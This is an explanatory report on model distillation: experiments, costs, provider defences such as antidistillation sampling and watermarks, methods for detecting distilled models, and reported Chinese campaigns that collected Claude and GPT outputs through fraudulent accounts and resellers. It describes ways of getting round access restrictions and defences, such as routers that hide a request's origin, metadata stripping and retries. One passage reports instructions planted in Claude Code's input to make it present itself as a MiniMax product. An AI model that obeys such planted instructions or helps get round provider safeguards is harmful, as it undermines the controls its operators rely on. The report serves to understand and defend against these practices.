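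Guha and colleagues used their best choices to build a dataset of 1.2 million examples. The student trained on it, OpenThinker3-7B, averaged 55.3 across 12 tests, while DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-weight model averaged 42.9. The two had different base models, so better data may not explain the whole difference. Unlike in the ChatGPT experiments, performance kept rising as the dataset grew. Scores from different papers are not directly comparable, since Guha and colleagues measured DeepSeek's model at 33.2% on GPQA Diamond, where DeepSeek had reported 49.1%.

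*Olmo 3* (2025) shows what such data can contribute to a complete model. The model's developers released the training data from every stage. Its 32-billion-weight reasoning version came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size after training on a sixth as many tokens. The two models differ in many other ways, so this was not a controlled test of distillation, and Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation contributed. Even that bound may be too high, because Epoch AI describes Olmo 3 as outperforming the best open models of its size, while Olmo 3's developers claim only to have narrowed the gap.

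### When the student writes and the teacher scores

A student that has practised only on somebody else's finished answers can go wrong when it writes its own. After a mistake that the teacher would not have made, it has to continue from a kind of text that its training never covered. On-policy distillation reduces this problem. As *Latent-MOPD* (2026) defines it, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores every token. *Nash-MOPD* (2026) uses this loss at each position:

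loss = Σ_v q(v) × log(q(v) / p(v))

Here q(v) and p(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to each possible next token v, given what the student has written so far. The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and large when the student assigns high probability to tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. Training averages the loss over all the tokens in the student's answers.

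Like the 2015 method, on-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities. *SAIL* (2026) compares them directly with the student's, so the two models must also divide text into compatible tokens. *Latent-MOPD* also uses the teacher's internal activations, for which a developer needs the weights. A follower can therefore learn more from open or stolen weights than from the same model behind an API. An API customer could instead ask the teacher to grade whole answers, but would get only one grade per answer, whereas on-policy distillation gives thousands. Lambert thinks such grading is too messy to bring much improvement, and too expensive with the strongest models.

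The published examples mostly combine a developer's own models. In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi describes using reinforcement learning to train specialist models in different fields. It then trained one student model on answers the student itself had generated, each scored by the relevant specialist. By Xiaomi's own measurements, the student matched or beat the strongest specialist in most fields. For a later model, MiMo-V2.5, Xiaomi added a reward for successful outcomes so that the student would not be limited by any single teacher, according to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026).

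This supports the idea that a student with several teachers can become better overall than any one of them. It is only weak evidence of how much a follower would gain from a stronger rival, since Xiaomi first had to create the specialists itself.

### Skills transfer better than facts

R1's smallest student beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests, scoring 28.9% against 9.3% on AIME and 83.9% against 74.6% on MATH-500. On GPQA Diamond, which requires more scientific knowledge, it scored 33.8% against GPT-4o's 49.9%. The ChatGPT imitations showed the same weakness on factual questions. A few billion tokens of worked problems can teach methods that apply to many new problems, but they contain only a small share of the facts in a pre-training dataset.

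More distillation may not fix this. OpenThinker3-7B did far better on average than DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight student, but it scored lower (10.2 against 12.4) on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many subjects. Both scores are so low that the difference may not mean much.

For the same reason, the amount of compute that distillation saves depends on the test. Epoch AI infers from the R1 results that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. It also considers the "mini" models, which OpenAI distilled from larger ones. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models often do worse on tests that depend on recalling facts.

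Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold. The threefold gain in the earlier calculations is consistent with that, but nobody has measured such a gain for a frontier model. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities.

### Reinforcement learning after distillation

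DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to improve its distilled models substantially but left that work to others. Two teams applied it to the 7-billion-weight student. In tests by Guha and colleagues, the student's average score rose from 42.9 to 52.9 with one team's training and to 51.6 with the other's. OpenThinker3-7B reached 55.3 without reinforcement learning. This suggests that better examples from a teacher can help small models about as much as further training by trial and error.

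Beren, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argued in June 2026 that the balance is different for the largest models, where distilled data mostly gives reinforcement learning a starting point and the big gains come afterwards. A model that never solves a problem has no success to reinforce, and a teacher's examples can get it to its first success sooner. A developer can do without the teacher by having its own model attempt each problem many times and training on the best attempts, but this takes more compute. Zyphra itself distils other companies' models, so Beren has some interest in playing down the practice.

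Lambert likewise thinks distillation has become less important as developers have scaled up reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the student has to learn from its own attempts, and another company's answers cannot replace them. Generating these attempts takes most of the compute, which is a serious constraint for a follower with few chips, and distillation does little to relieve it.

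*DeepSeek-R1* gives some idea of what example answers add to reinforcement learning in a large model. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, scored 77.9% on AIME, and R1, which also learned from examples, scored 79.8%. The difference was much larger on Aider, a test of code editing, where R1-Zero scored 12.2% and R1 scored 53.3%. R1-Zero's answers also mixed languages and were hard to read. The examples seem to have helped most in making the model usable for a wider range of tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* describes most of the examples as output from the company's own models, so they did not have to come from a stronger teacher.

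### What the teacher's answers cost

Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens of data. At an illustrative price of $20 per million output tokens, a developer would pay about $80,000. Discarding wrong answers would raise the bill, to $160,000 if half of the tokens were wasted. The 20 billion tokens that Interconnects reports for Olmo 3's fine-tuning set would cost $400,000 at the same price.

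Training the student takes little compute by comparison. At six arithmetic operations per weight per token, a common rule of thumb, three passes over 4.3 billion tokens would take a 32-billion-weight model about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations. That is less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for training R1. The figure excludes pre-training the student's base model, which takes far more compute and which Alibaba had already done in these experiments.

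But R1 was not very expensive to post-train either. DeepSeek estimates that training R1-Zero and R1 cost $294,000, at a rental price of $2 per GPU hour (one hour's use of one chip). That total includes $10,000 to generate the fine-tuning examples but excludes pre-training the base model. The $80,000 for R1's answers is more than a quarter of the total, so a follower with its own strong base model would not have saved much money on those runs. It would have saved more by avoiding the failed attempts that came before them, and would save more with a teacher whose post-training cost many millions of dollars.

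For a developer short of chips, where the computing happens may matter more than its price. Generating synthetic data for Olmo 3 took about 4.9 million GPU hours on the Frontier supercomputer, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*. When a developer uses a teacher through an API, the teacher's owner does this computing. Interconnects describes distillation as a way to get more compute that is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. Good prompts are harder to buy, and Lambert says that collecting them is now often the most difficult part, especially prompts that come with an environment where the student can practise during later reinforcement learning.

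## Whether distillation can be blocked or detected

In the experiments above, nobody tried to stop the student model from learning. A commercial provider can try to make its answers less useful as training data, detect bulk collection as it happens, or show afterwards that a rival's model was distilled from its own.

### Making answers less useful for training

The simplest defence is to hide the model's reasoning traces, the text most useful for distillation. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI gives users of its o-series models only a summary of the reasoning, and that Anthropic did the same with Claude 4. But hiding traces offers limited protection. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which outsiders recovered hidden traces in bulk, and another in which traces rebuilt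 from answers and short summaries gave a student model much of the benefit of the originals.

Other defences change the text itself. A language model normally draws each token at random according to its probabilities. Antidistillation sampling, which a team led by Yash Savani introduced in 2025, tilts the draw towards tokens that would harm a student:

chance of a token ∝ p × exp(λ × h)

Here p is the teacher's ordinary probability for the token, h is the estimated harm to a student that trains on it, and λ sets the strength of the defence. If λ × h is 0.7, the token's probability relative to that of a harmless token about doubles. To estimate h, the provider takes a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student, then copies it and trains the copy for one step towards worse performance. Training on tokens that the copy favours more than the original does is likely to make a real student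 worse too.

The teacher has to continue from these tokens too, so it makes more mistakes. In *Answer-then-Edit*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured both effects on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The teacher was DeepSeek's distilled model with 7 billion weights, and the student in this comparison was a Llama model with 3 billion.

| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
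|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 66.3% |
| Antidistillation sampling | 71.7% | 28.4% |
| DOGe, which retrains the teacher's last layer | 91.8% | 61.9% |
| Answer-then-Edit | 90.7% | 19.0% |

Answer-then-Edit is one of several methods that rewrite the reasoning trace after the teacher has finished. A small model reduces the trace to a skeleton of the main steps and how they depend on one another, without the working. A program then merges neighbouring steps at random, within limits. Finally, the teacher is instructed to rewrite the result as dense, formal prose without step-by-step derivations. The idea comes from research on human learners, who also struggle with badly organised explanations. Reducing the trace to a skeleton, without the merging and rewriting, lowered the student's score from 66.3% to 44.3%.

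Editing the reasoning traces leaves the teacher's final answer unchanged, so honest users still get it. ChatGPT rated the edited traces at most 6.2% less natural than the originals, while antidistillation sampling lowered the rating by 27% to 47%. But a trace without its working is less useful to a customer who wants to check a solution or learn from it, and the naturalness rating does not measure this directly. Editing also roughly doubles the processing time. A follower could still use the correct final answers to grade its own model's attempts in reinforcement learning.

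### Why a defence can look stronger than it is

Researchers have usually tested these defences against a distiller who asks each question once and trains on whatever answer it gets. Libon and colleagues argue that a result means little unless the researchers state how many distinct questions the distiller has (the data budget), how many times it can query the teacher (the query budget) and which options the API offers. The two budgets differ because good questions are expensive to produce, while repeating one takes only another query.

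A retest of antidistillation sampling used 5,231 GSM8K questions and five strengths of the defense. Basic cleaning of the collected text, which the provider cannot prevent, recovered much of the student's lost accuracy without extra queries. At the three weakest strengths, using twice as many queries as questions made the student nearly as accurate as one trained on undefended answers. A small change in the available API options added about five more percentage points.

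Stronger settings do not solve the problem, because they also give honest customers more wrong answers. Those customers will retry, so Libon and colleagues think a fair test should let the distiller retry as often as a customer would need to. With that many retries, the student recovered almost all of its accuracy at the higher settings too. The same defence could therefore appear to reduce a student's accuracy by 40% or by only a few percent, depending on how many retries the test allows.

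This test covered one defence, one set of fairly easy questions and one small student model. Retrying may help less against Answer-then-Edit, which removes information from every trace. But the students in Li and colleagues' main tests trained on the edited traces as they were, so the results are probably an upper limit on the protection the method gives.

### Catching collection while it happens

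A provider can also look for distillers among its customers. Anthropic says it has built classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" systems that search API traffic for patterns typical of distillation, including attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning. Other tools look for accounts that act together. Anthropic has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which it says people most often exploit to set up fraudulent accounts. It shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

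Distillation is hard to detect from a single request. A prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning could come from any business, and Anthropic became suspicious only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, acknowledges that every collection method it lists also has harmless uses. For example, distillers ask a strong model to grade answers and explain its grading, but researchers routinely do this to evaluate their own models. Resellers make detection harder by mixing distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers.

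Closing accounts may achieve little when distillers can easily get new ones. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the US think tank IAPS, argues that detection without credible enforcement is unlikely to change distillers' behaviour, because what they can expect to lose by getting caught is trivial compared with the value of what they collect.

This may be why the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommended altering answers in their September 2026 advisory. A distiller who loses an account knows to open another, but one who receives subtly worse answers may keep training on them. The agencies suggested that providers tell legitimate researchers about the changes but not suspected distillers, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Applying a defence only to suspects would also spare most customers the loss of accuracy that antidistillation sampling causes.

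The Next Web objects that every false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and has no way of knowing. Even an accurate classifier could produce many false positives. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to distillers, and its classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging one honest account in a thousand. It would flag 990 distilling accounts and 999 honest ones. Anthropic's announcement gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how realistic this example is. An honest customer whose account is closed can complain, but one who unknowingly receives altered code or medical information might act on it.

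Subtle changes may also do little damage to the student model. Guha and colleagues' student models did no better when a model had checked the solutions they were trained on, so adding wrong answers might have little effect. The results for Answer-then-Edit suggest that damaging the reasoning works better, but customers are more likely to notice damaged reasoning.

Anthropic may already have used a covert measure of this kind. Libon and colleagues report that leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained a feature that silently adds fake tool descriptions to the model's instructions. Anyone recording the sessions as training data would presumably collect false material along with the real.

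### Tracing a finished model to its teacher

Some models introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This is only weak evidence of distillation, though people often take it as proof. A model trained on ordinary web pages may pick up these introductions from conversations that users have posted. A developer that did distil could delete them before training, so their absence proves little either.

A more systematic approach, membership inference, tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Models tend to predict text they have trained on better than similar text they have not, but the difference on a single text is usually too small to be useful. In tests by Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, a method that looked at one text at a time caught under 10% of cases when allowed to wrongly flag 5% of innocent ones.

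Chen and Du got much better results by adding up the evidence from 500 questions. They trained 50 "shadow" models on a teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers to the same questions, then checked which group a suspect resembled more. The suspect's p-value, the chance that an independently trained model would match the teacher at least as closely, is

p = (1 + k) / (M + 1)

where M is the number of independent shadow models and k is how many of them score at least as high as the suspect. The test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent one at a significance level of 0.02. With 50 independent shadow models, p cannot fall below 1/51, or about 0.02, however clear the evidence is. Reaching 0.001 would take 999.

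Training so many models is feasible when each has 3 billion weights, as here, but would be extremely expensive for models near the frontier. The test also requires the auditor to know some of the questions in the suspect model's training data and to be able to imitate how its developer trained it. Because the independent models learned from reference answers, the experiment does not show whether the test would clear a model that learned from a different teacher.

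Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, address the choice between teachers. They take answers from several candidate teachers and compare how well the suspect and an earlier version of it predict them:

score = loss of the earlier version − loss of the suspect

The teacher with the highest score is the most likely source, because training moved the suspect model furthest towards that teacher's text. In controlled experiments with four candidate teachers, the method identified the right one for all 19 students. Without the earlier version as a reference, it was right for 29% of the students that had learned from Llama and for none of the others. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the best match was DeepSeek-R1.

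The method requires a suitable earlier model and the suspect's token probabilities. It also assumes at most one teacher, although real developers may use several. The candidate teachers may also have been distilled from one another, in which case a match could point to a model related to the true teacher.

### Watermarks that survive into the student

A provider can make distillation easier to detect by watermarking its model's text. In a common type of watermark, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a random "green" list of possible next tokens, and the provider makes these slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but a student model trained on enough of the text picks up a weaker version of the same preference.

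If chance alone would make a share γ of the student's tokens green, and the tester observes a share g in n separate contexts, Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a cautious p-value:

p = exp(−2n × (g − γ)²)

A tester can detect a very weak preference for green tokens by collecting enough text. Suppose γ is 50% and the student picks green tokens 52% of the time. With 1,000 contexts, p is 0.45, which is no evidence of a preference. With 10,000, p is about 0.0003.

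A stronger watermark is easier to detect but makes the teacher's answers worse. Xu and colleagues limit the damage by using a stand-in student to choose the green tokens that a real student is most likely to absorb. At equal teacher accuracy on GSM8K, this lowered the detection p-value from 0.09 to 0.01.

Chang and colleagues at Meta developed a more sensitive test that needs only text from the suspect model. They calculate how training on that text would change the weights of a small third model, and remove the part of the change that text from unmarked models also produces. They then compare what is left with the changes produced by the teacher's text under its real key and under 999 decoy keys. If the real key matches best, p is 0.001.

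They tried this on 1,200 student models that had learned mathematics from watermarked text. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of them when the watermark depended on a one-token context and 45% when it depended on three tokens. An older test detected 29% and 1.3% respectively. The watermark was still detectable when reinforcement learning followed distillation, which matters because developers now rely so heavily on reinforcement learning. Further fine-tuning on other text weakened detection considerably, and the test worked no better than chance when watermarked text made up only a small part of the training data. It also detected little when they used code or chat instead of mathematics, so a negative result does not prove that a model wasn't trained on watermarked text.

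According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released from August 2026 onwards. The watermark cannot help trace student models trained only on text from older Claude models.

### What a provider, a court or a government could establish

A provider with good logs can show that linked accounts collected many answers on particular subjects. The logs also contain the questions that Chen and Du's test requires, so the provider could test a suspected open-weight model for the influence of those answers. If the answers were watermarked, it could test a closed model as well. A positive result would not show how the text reached the developer, who might have found it online or trained on another model's outputs that carried the same pattern. Watermark detection requires a large share of the training text to be watermarked, which makes accidental copying less likely,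 at least when the developer has fine-tuned the model on a small dataset.

A court would have to be careful with the error rates, because a p-value of 0.02 means that about one in fifty innocent models would look this suspicious, not that there is a 98% chance the developer distilled. The published rates also may not apply to frontier models, since the largest student in Chang and colleagues' main comparison had 8.2 billion weights, compared with 671 billion in R1. An independent expert would probably need to repeat the test on models closer in size and training to the suspected model.

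A government may be able to identify a collector that no single company could, because it can combine logs from several providers with its own intelligence about who controls the accounts. However, none of these tests measures how much the collected answers improved the resulting model.

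## Reports of distillation campaigns and what they establish

Most of the public evidence that Chinese developers have distilled US models without permission comes from the companies that own those models. The US government has also made accusations, and Chinese research papers and people in the Chinese AI industry provide information from the Chinese side.

### From suspicion to figures

In January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 was unsettling the technology industry, OpenAI told Reuters that groups in China were trying to replicate US models through distillation. OpenAI was still reviewing whether DeepSeek had done so improperly, according to Asia Financial's *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard*.

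On 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek directly in a memo to the House Select Committee on China. According to Seetharaman and Arámburo's report for Reuters, OpenAI wrote that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. OpenAI also alleged that other Chinese developers and university laboratories were using its models in ways that would help them build competitors, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Google published a warning about distillation the same day. In April, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a US think tank, told Congress that xAI had also reported attacks.

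Eleven days after OpenAI's memo, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had distilled Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* reports that in June Anthropic told US senators and White House officials that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run the largest campaign so far, using almost 25,000 accounts. Anthropic's September figures, reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), are far higher.

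| Developer | Collection period | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day | Anthropic's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | – | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | – | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | – | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | 640,000 | June 2026 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | September 2026 |
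| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 250,000 | September 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | September 2026 |
| Zhipu AI (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | September 2026 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | September 2026 |

The two Alibaba counts overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. But even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the first count took place in May and early June, at least 122 million of those in the second must have come after 5 June. That is about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. Either Alibaba sharply increased its collection, or Anthropic later traced more accounts to it. Either explanation could also apply to DeepSeek, whose count for two weeks in July was 80 times its entire February figure.

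### Who sent the requests, and why

Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, and Anthropic used metadata to trace them to specific researchers at DeepSeek. Metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and found that the timing fitted MiniMax's public product plans.

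If these details are correct, they are good evidence of who sent the requests. Their purpose is harder to establish, because Chinese engineers also use Claude to write software. Two hundred people sending 50 prompts a day would produce DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in about two weeks.

In DeepSeek's case, the content of the requests is stronger evidence of distillation than their number. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts had Claude grade answers against set criteria, write out the reasoning behind answers that were already complete, and answer questions about dissidents and party leaders in ways that would pass Chinese censorship. Engineers looking for help with their code would have little reason to ask for any of this.

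The Alibaba figures are more ambiguous. A coding agent, a model that carries out programming tasks in many steps, sends a new request at almost every step. Alibaba is big enough to employ 16,000 programmers, who would account for the full 1.6 million requests if each generated 100 a day. Anthropic says the campaign targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning, but programmers would also use Claude for these. It told officials that the activity resembled the earlier campaigns, whose prompts were highly repetitive and concentrated on a few skills. Outsiders cannot check the resemblance, because Anthropic's public account of those campaigns summarises the logs and paraphrases only one prompt.

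### Resellers and second-hand conversations

Because Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, customers there go through intermediaries known as transfer stations. A transfer station controls many accounts with US providers, forwards each customer's prompt through one of those accounts and sends back the answer. The provider sees the station's account but not the customer. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

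Most users of these services may have nothing to do with distillation. Lawfare lists professors, students, software developers and hobbyists among the customers, some of whom pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. If a provider asks for in-person identity checks, agents may travel to low-income countries to recruit people who can pass them.

Individual accounts can look unremarkable. The 28.8 million exchanges in Anthropic's letter, spread over almost 25,000 accounts and 45 days, average about 26 per account per day, which a busy ordinary customer could easily exceed. Every published count therefore depends on how well Anthropic separated a developer's requests from those of the reseller's other customers.

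A developer can avoid contact with the provider by buying conversations that other people have had with the provider's model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct collection. A transfer station could keep copies of everything that passes through it, and the provider would see only the original customers in its logs. Anthropic's counts would not include such purchases, so they could understate how much of Claude's output reached Chinese developers even if they overstate how much those developers requested themselves. The buyer could not choose the questions, although real programming sessions may well be useful training material.

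### The US government's account

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged in a memorandum known as NSTM-4 that foreign entities, particularly Chinese ones, were running industrial-scale campaigns to distil US frontier models. But he argued that the abilities of the resulting models might not last as providers got better at detecting and limiting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

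The State Department then asked its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments. TechRadar reports that the department's cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies that Anthropic had accused in February. In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3, according to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*.

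The fullest official account is advisory AA26-251A, which the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued on 8 September and which covers six companies. The details below come from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* and The Next Web.

| Company | Alleged period | Alleged teachers | Alleged use |
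|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since late 2024 | A dozen Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | R1 and V3, including reasoning, legal work and agentic tasks |
| Moonshot | Since mid-2025 | 18 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K2 and K3, including coding, mathematics and computer vision |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude and GPT-5 | Qwen's customer service and agentic tasks |
| MiniMax | Not given | Claude and Gemini models | MiniMax M2, including reasoning and reinforcement learning |
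| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 models | Step 4's coding and agentic tasks |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning |

The agencies also say the companies used software that chose among accounts, cloud platforms and resellers by price, removed identifying metadata and switched to another route when one closed. StepFun allegedly pooled its employees' accounts and spread sessions across them. They say MiniMax tried to get Claude Code to treat itself as a MiniMax product by planting instructions in its input.

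It is unclear how far this independently confirms the companies' claims. Some details, such as MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model, had already appeared in Anthropic's February announcement, and the agencies cite industry disclosures about proxy networks. But Anthropic could not have seen requests to Gemini or Grok in its own logs, so the agencies must also have drawn on other companies or on intelligence. Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts partly support each other, since each company separately reported that DeepSeek was using intermediaries to get around that company's restrictions. However, both companies have a commercial interest in the accusation and were already in contact with the government.

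Most of the models that the agencies name as teachers of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 came out after R1 and V3 did. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before the release of Claude 3.7, three later Claude models, Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Of the named teachers, only some versions of GPT-4 were available early enough. The agencies may have meant the updated versions that DeepSeek released later in 2025. If so, most of the list is irrelevant to the original models, which did most to persuade people that China was catching up.

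The agencies describe distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. This can hardly be true of pre-training, which takes trillions of tokens, while the agencies mention billions. It could be true of post-training, but EconoTimes notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

The agencies are more careful about the Chinese state's role, writing that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that they present no direct evidence that Beijing directed or coordinated the campaigns. CyberScoop's summary goes a little further, describing the practice as tacitly encouraged.

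### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The agencies also say that the best-known number in the debate, the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as the cost of training V3, is misleading because it leaves out "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation". DeepSeek had said that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, so it was never an estimate of the cost of developing such a model from scratch.

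Paying for the teacher model's answers would have added little to the $5.6 million figure. At the $20 per million tokens used earlier, ten billion tokens would cost $200,000, less than 4% of that figure, and a reseller might charge much less. The agencies' objection makes more sense if "true cost" includes what US companies spent on developing the teacher models. DeepSeek did not have to pay for that development, but a country without access to a stronger model would have to do the equivalent work itself. SecureWorld notes that the agencies offer no independent accounting of the cost, so it remains unknown how much the US companies' spending contributed.

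### What Chinese documents and insiders reveal

Some evidence comes from Chinese sources and does not depend on US companies or agencies. For the article The Straits Times carried in November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In an April 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the material, then trained smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, then using the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work.

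In these public papers, Chinese researchers openly admit to training models on US models' answers. Reuters also found companies that had built software to automate the process, and specialist workers who prepared the training material. The Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, found Chinese research that describes or proposes distilled models for surveillance, military and cyber operations. However, both of Reuters' examples concern smaller models, and using GPT-4o in a published experiment is very different from secretly collecting millions of answers for a flagship model.

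The government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation but contain no instruction to distil American models. In January 2026, eight Chinese agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports model training, fine-tuning and distillation for industrial use. One of its aims is to make AI cheap enough for factories, and a company could pursue that by distilling its own models or other Chinese ones.

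Anonymous industry sources have revealed more. One told Reuters that Moonshot was increasingly distilling models from Google and Meta because Claude and ChatGPT had become harder to access, according to cash.ch's *US-Embargo wirft China bei KI-Entwicklung offenbar zurück*. Another told Reuters that Chinese developers had asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection for training begins. This is some evidence that someone was collecting answers on a large scale, although a company might also ask to find out which ordinary uses were safe.

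### Chinese replies and distillation in the other direction

Moonshot has repeatedly rejected the accusations and credits its progress to a redesigned software architecture. Alibaba had no comment on Anthropic's letter, and none of the six companies in the September advisory responded to requests for comment on it. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek acknowledged that V3's pre-training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denied adding such text on purpose. This does not settle what the company did in post-training.

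After the September advisory, China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral method that developers around the world use, including American ones. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Chinese regulators had been more conciliatory in July, when they told US officials in Chengdu that they were open to acting if the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitments.

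Some people in the US industry also regard learning from rivals as normal. In January 2025 Naveen Rao, then a vice president at the US software company Databricks, compared it to carmakers buying and examining one another's engines. He added that Databricks did not distil models whose terms prohibited it. The comparison works for a company that obtains answers as an ordinary customer, but less well for one that uses tens of thousands of accounts under false identities.

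Other critics accuse the US companies of hypocrisy. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over its alleged downloading of books from pirate libraries, as Fortune (2026) reports. This may weaken Anthropic's moral case against distillers, but it doesn't affect whether the company's logs are accurate.

In July China's commerce ministry accused "many" American AI companies of distilling Chinese models. Western researchers have openly trained models on the output of Chinese ones. For example, Guha and colleagues, many of them at US universities, trained OpenThinker3 on answers from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. But Alibaba had released QwQ as an open-weight model under a licence that permits such use, so the researchers did not need fake accounts or hidden access. The case supports the ministry's point that distillation is common on both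 sides, but it differs from the conduct Anthropic and OpenAI complain about.

### How much text the campaigns could have produced

Anthropic counts exchanges, whereas experiments on distillation usually measure training data in tokens. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges had produced as much text as one of DeepSeek's worked mathematics solutions, about 6,100 tokens, the total would be roughly 80 billion tokens. But MiniMax mainly targeted agentic coding, in which a single step may be a short command. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, the total would be 13 billion.

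Both estimates are large compared with the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. On the same assumptions, Moonshot's February count comes to between 3 and 21 billion tokens. DeepSeek is the company most closely associated with distillation, but its February count comes to between 0.15 and 0.9 billion tokens, well short of the dataset it built from R1. Its July count would be between 12 and 74 billion.

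The exchanges may cover far fewer separate tasks. If a coding agent took 50 steps per task, 13 million exchanges would cover 260,000 tasks. That could still be a valuable dataset, because each task would show how Claude plans, uses tools and recovers from mistakes.

### Why volume does not show benefit

A developer that collects 80 billion tokens may train on only a small part of them. Some answers are repetitive or wrong, and some serve only to test prompts or compare Claude with the developer's own model. When Claude grades an answer, the exchange may produce little more than a score. A small collection of answers to well-chosen questions could help more than a huge collection.

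Only the accused developer could measure how much the collected answers helped, by training the same model with and without them. Anthropic followed MiniMax's campaign from data collection to the release of the model, but it could not know how well that model would have performed without Claude's answers.

A sudden loss of access could roughly substitute for this comparison, and something close to that happened in autumn 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences from September, and in October Anthropic said early results showed distillers were getting 90% to 99% less data. Chinese researchers told the technology site 36Kr that data they used to get in one attempt could now take ten, according to CafeF's *Anthropic và OpenAI chặn chưng cất dữ liệu* (2026). By late November, insiders expected Z.AI's next flagship model to arrive several months late and Moonshot to release new models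 once a year instead of twice.

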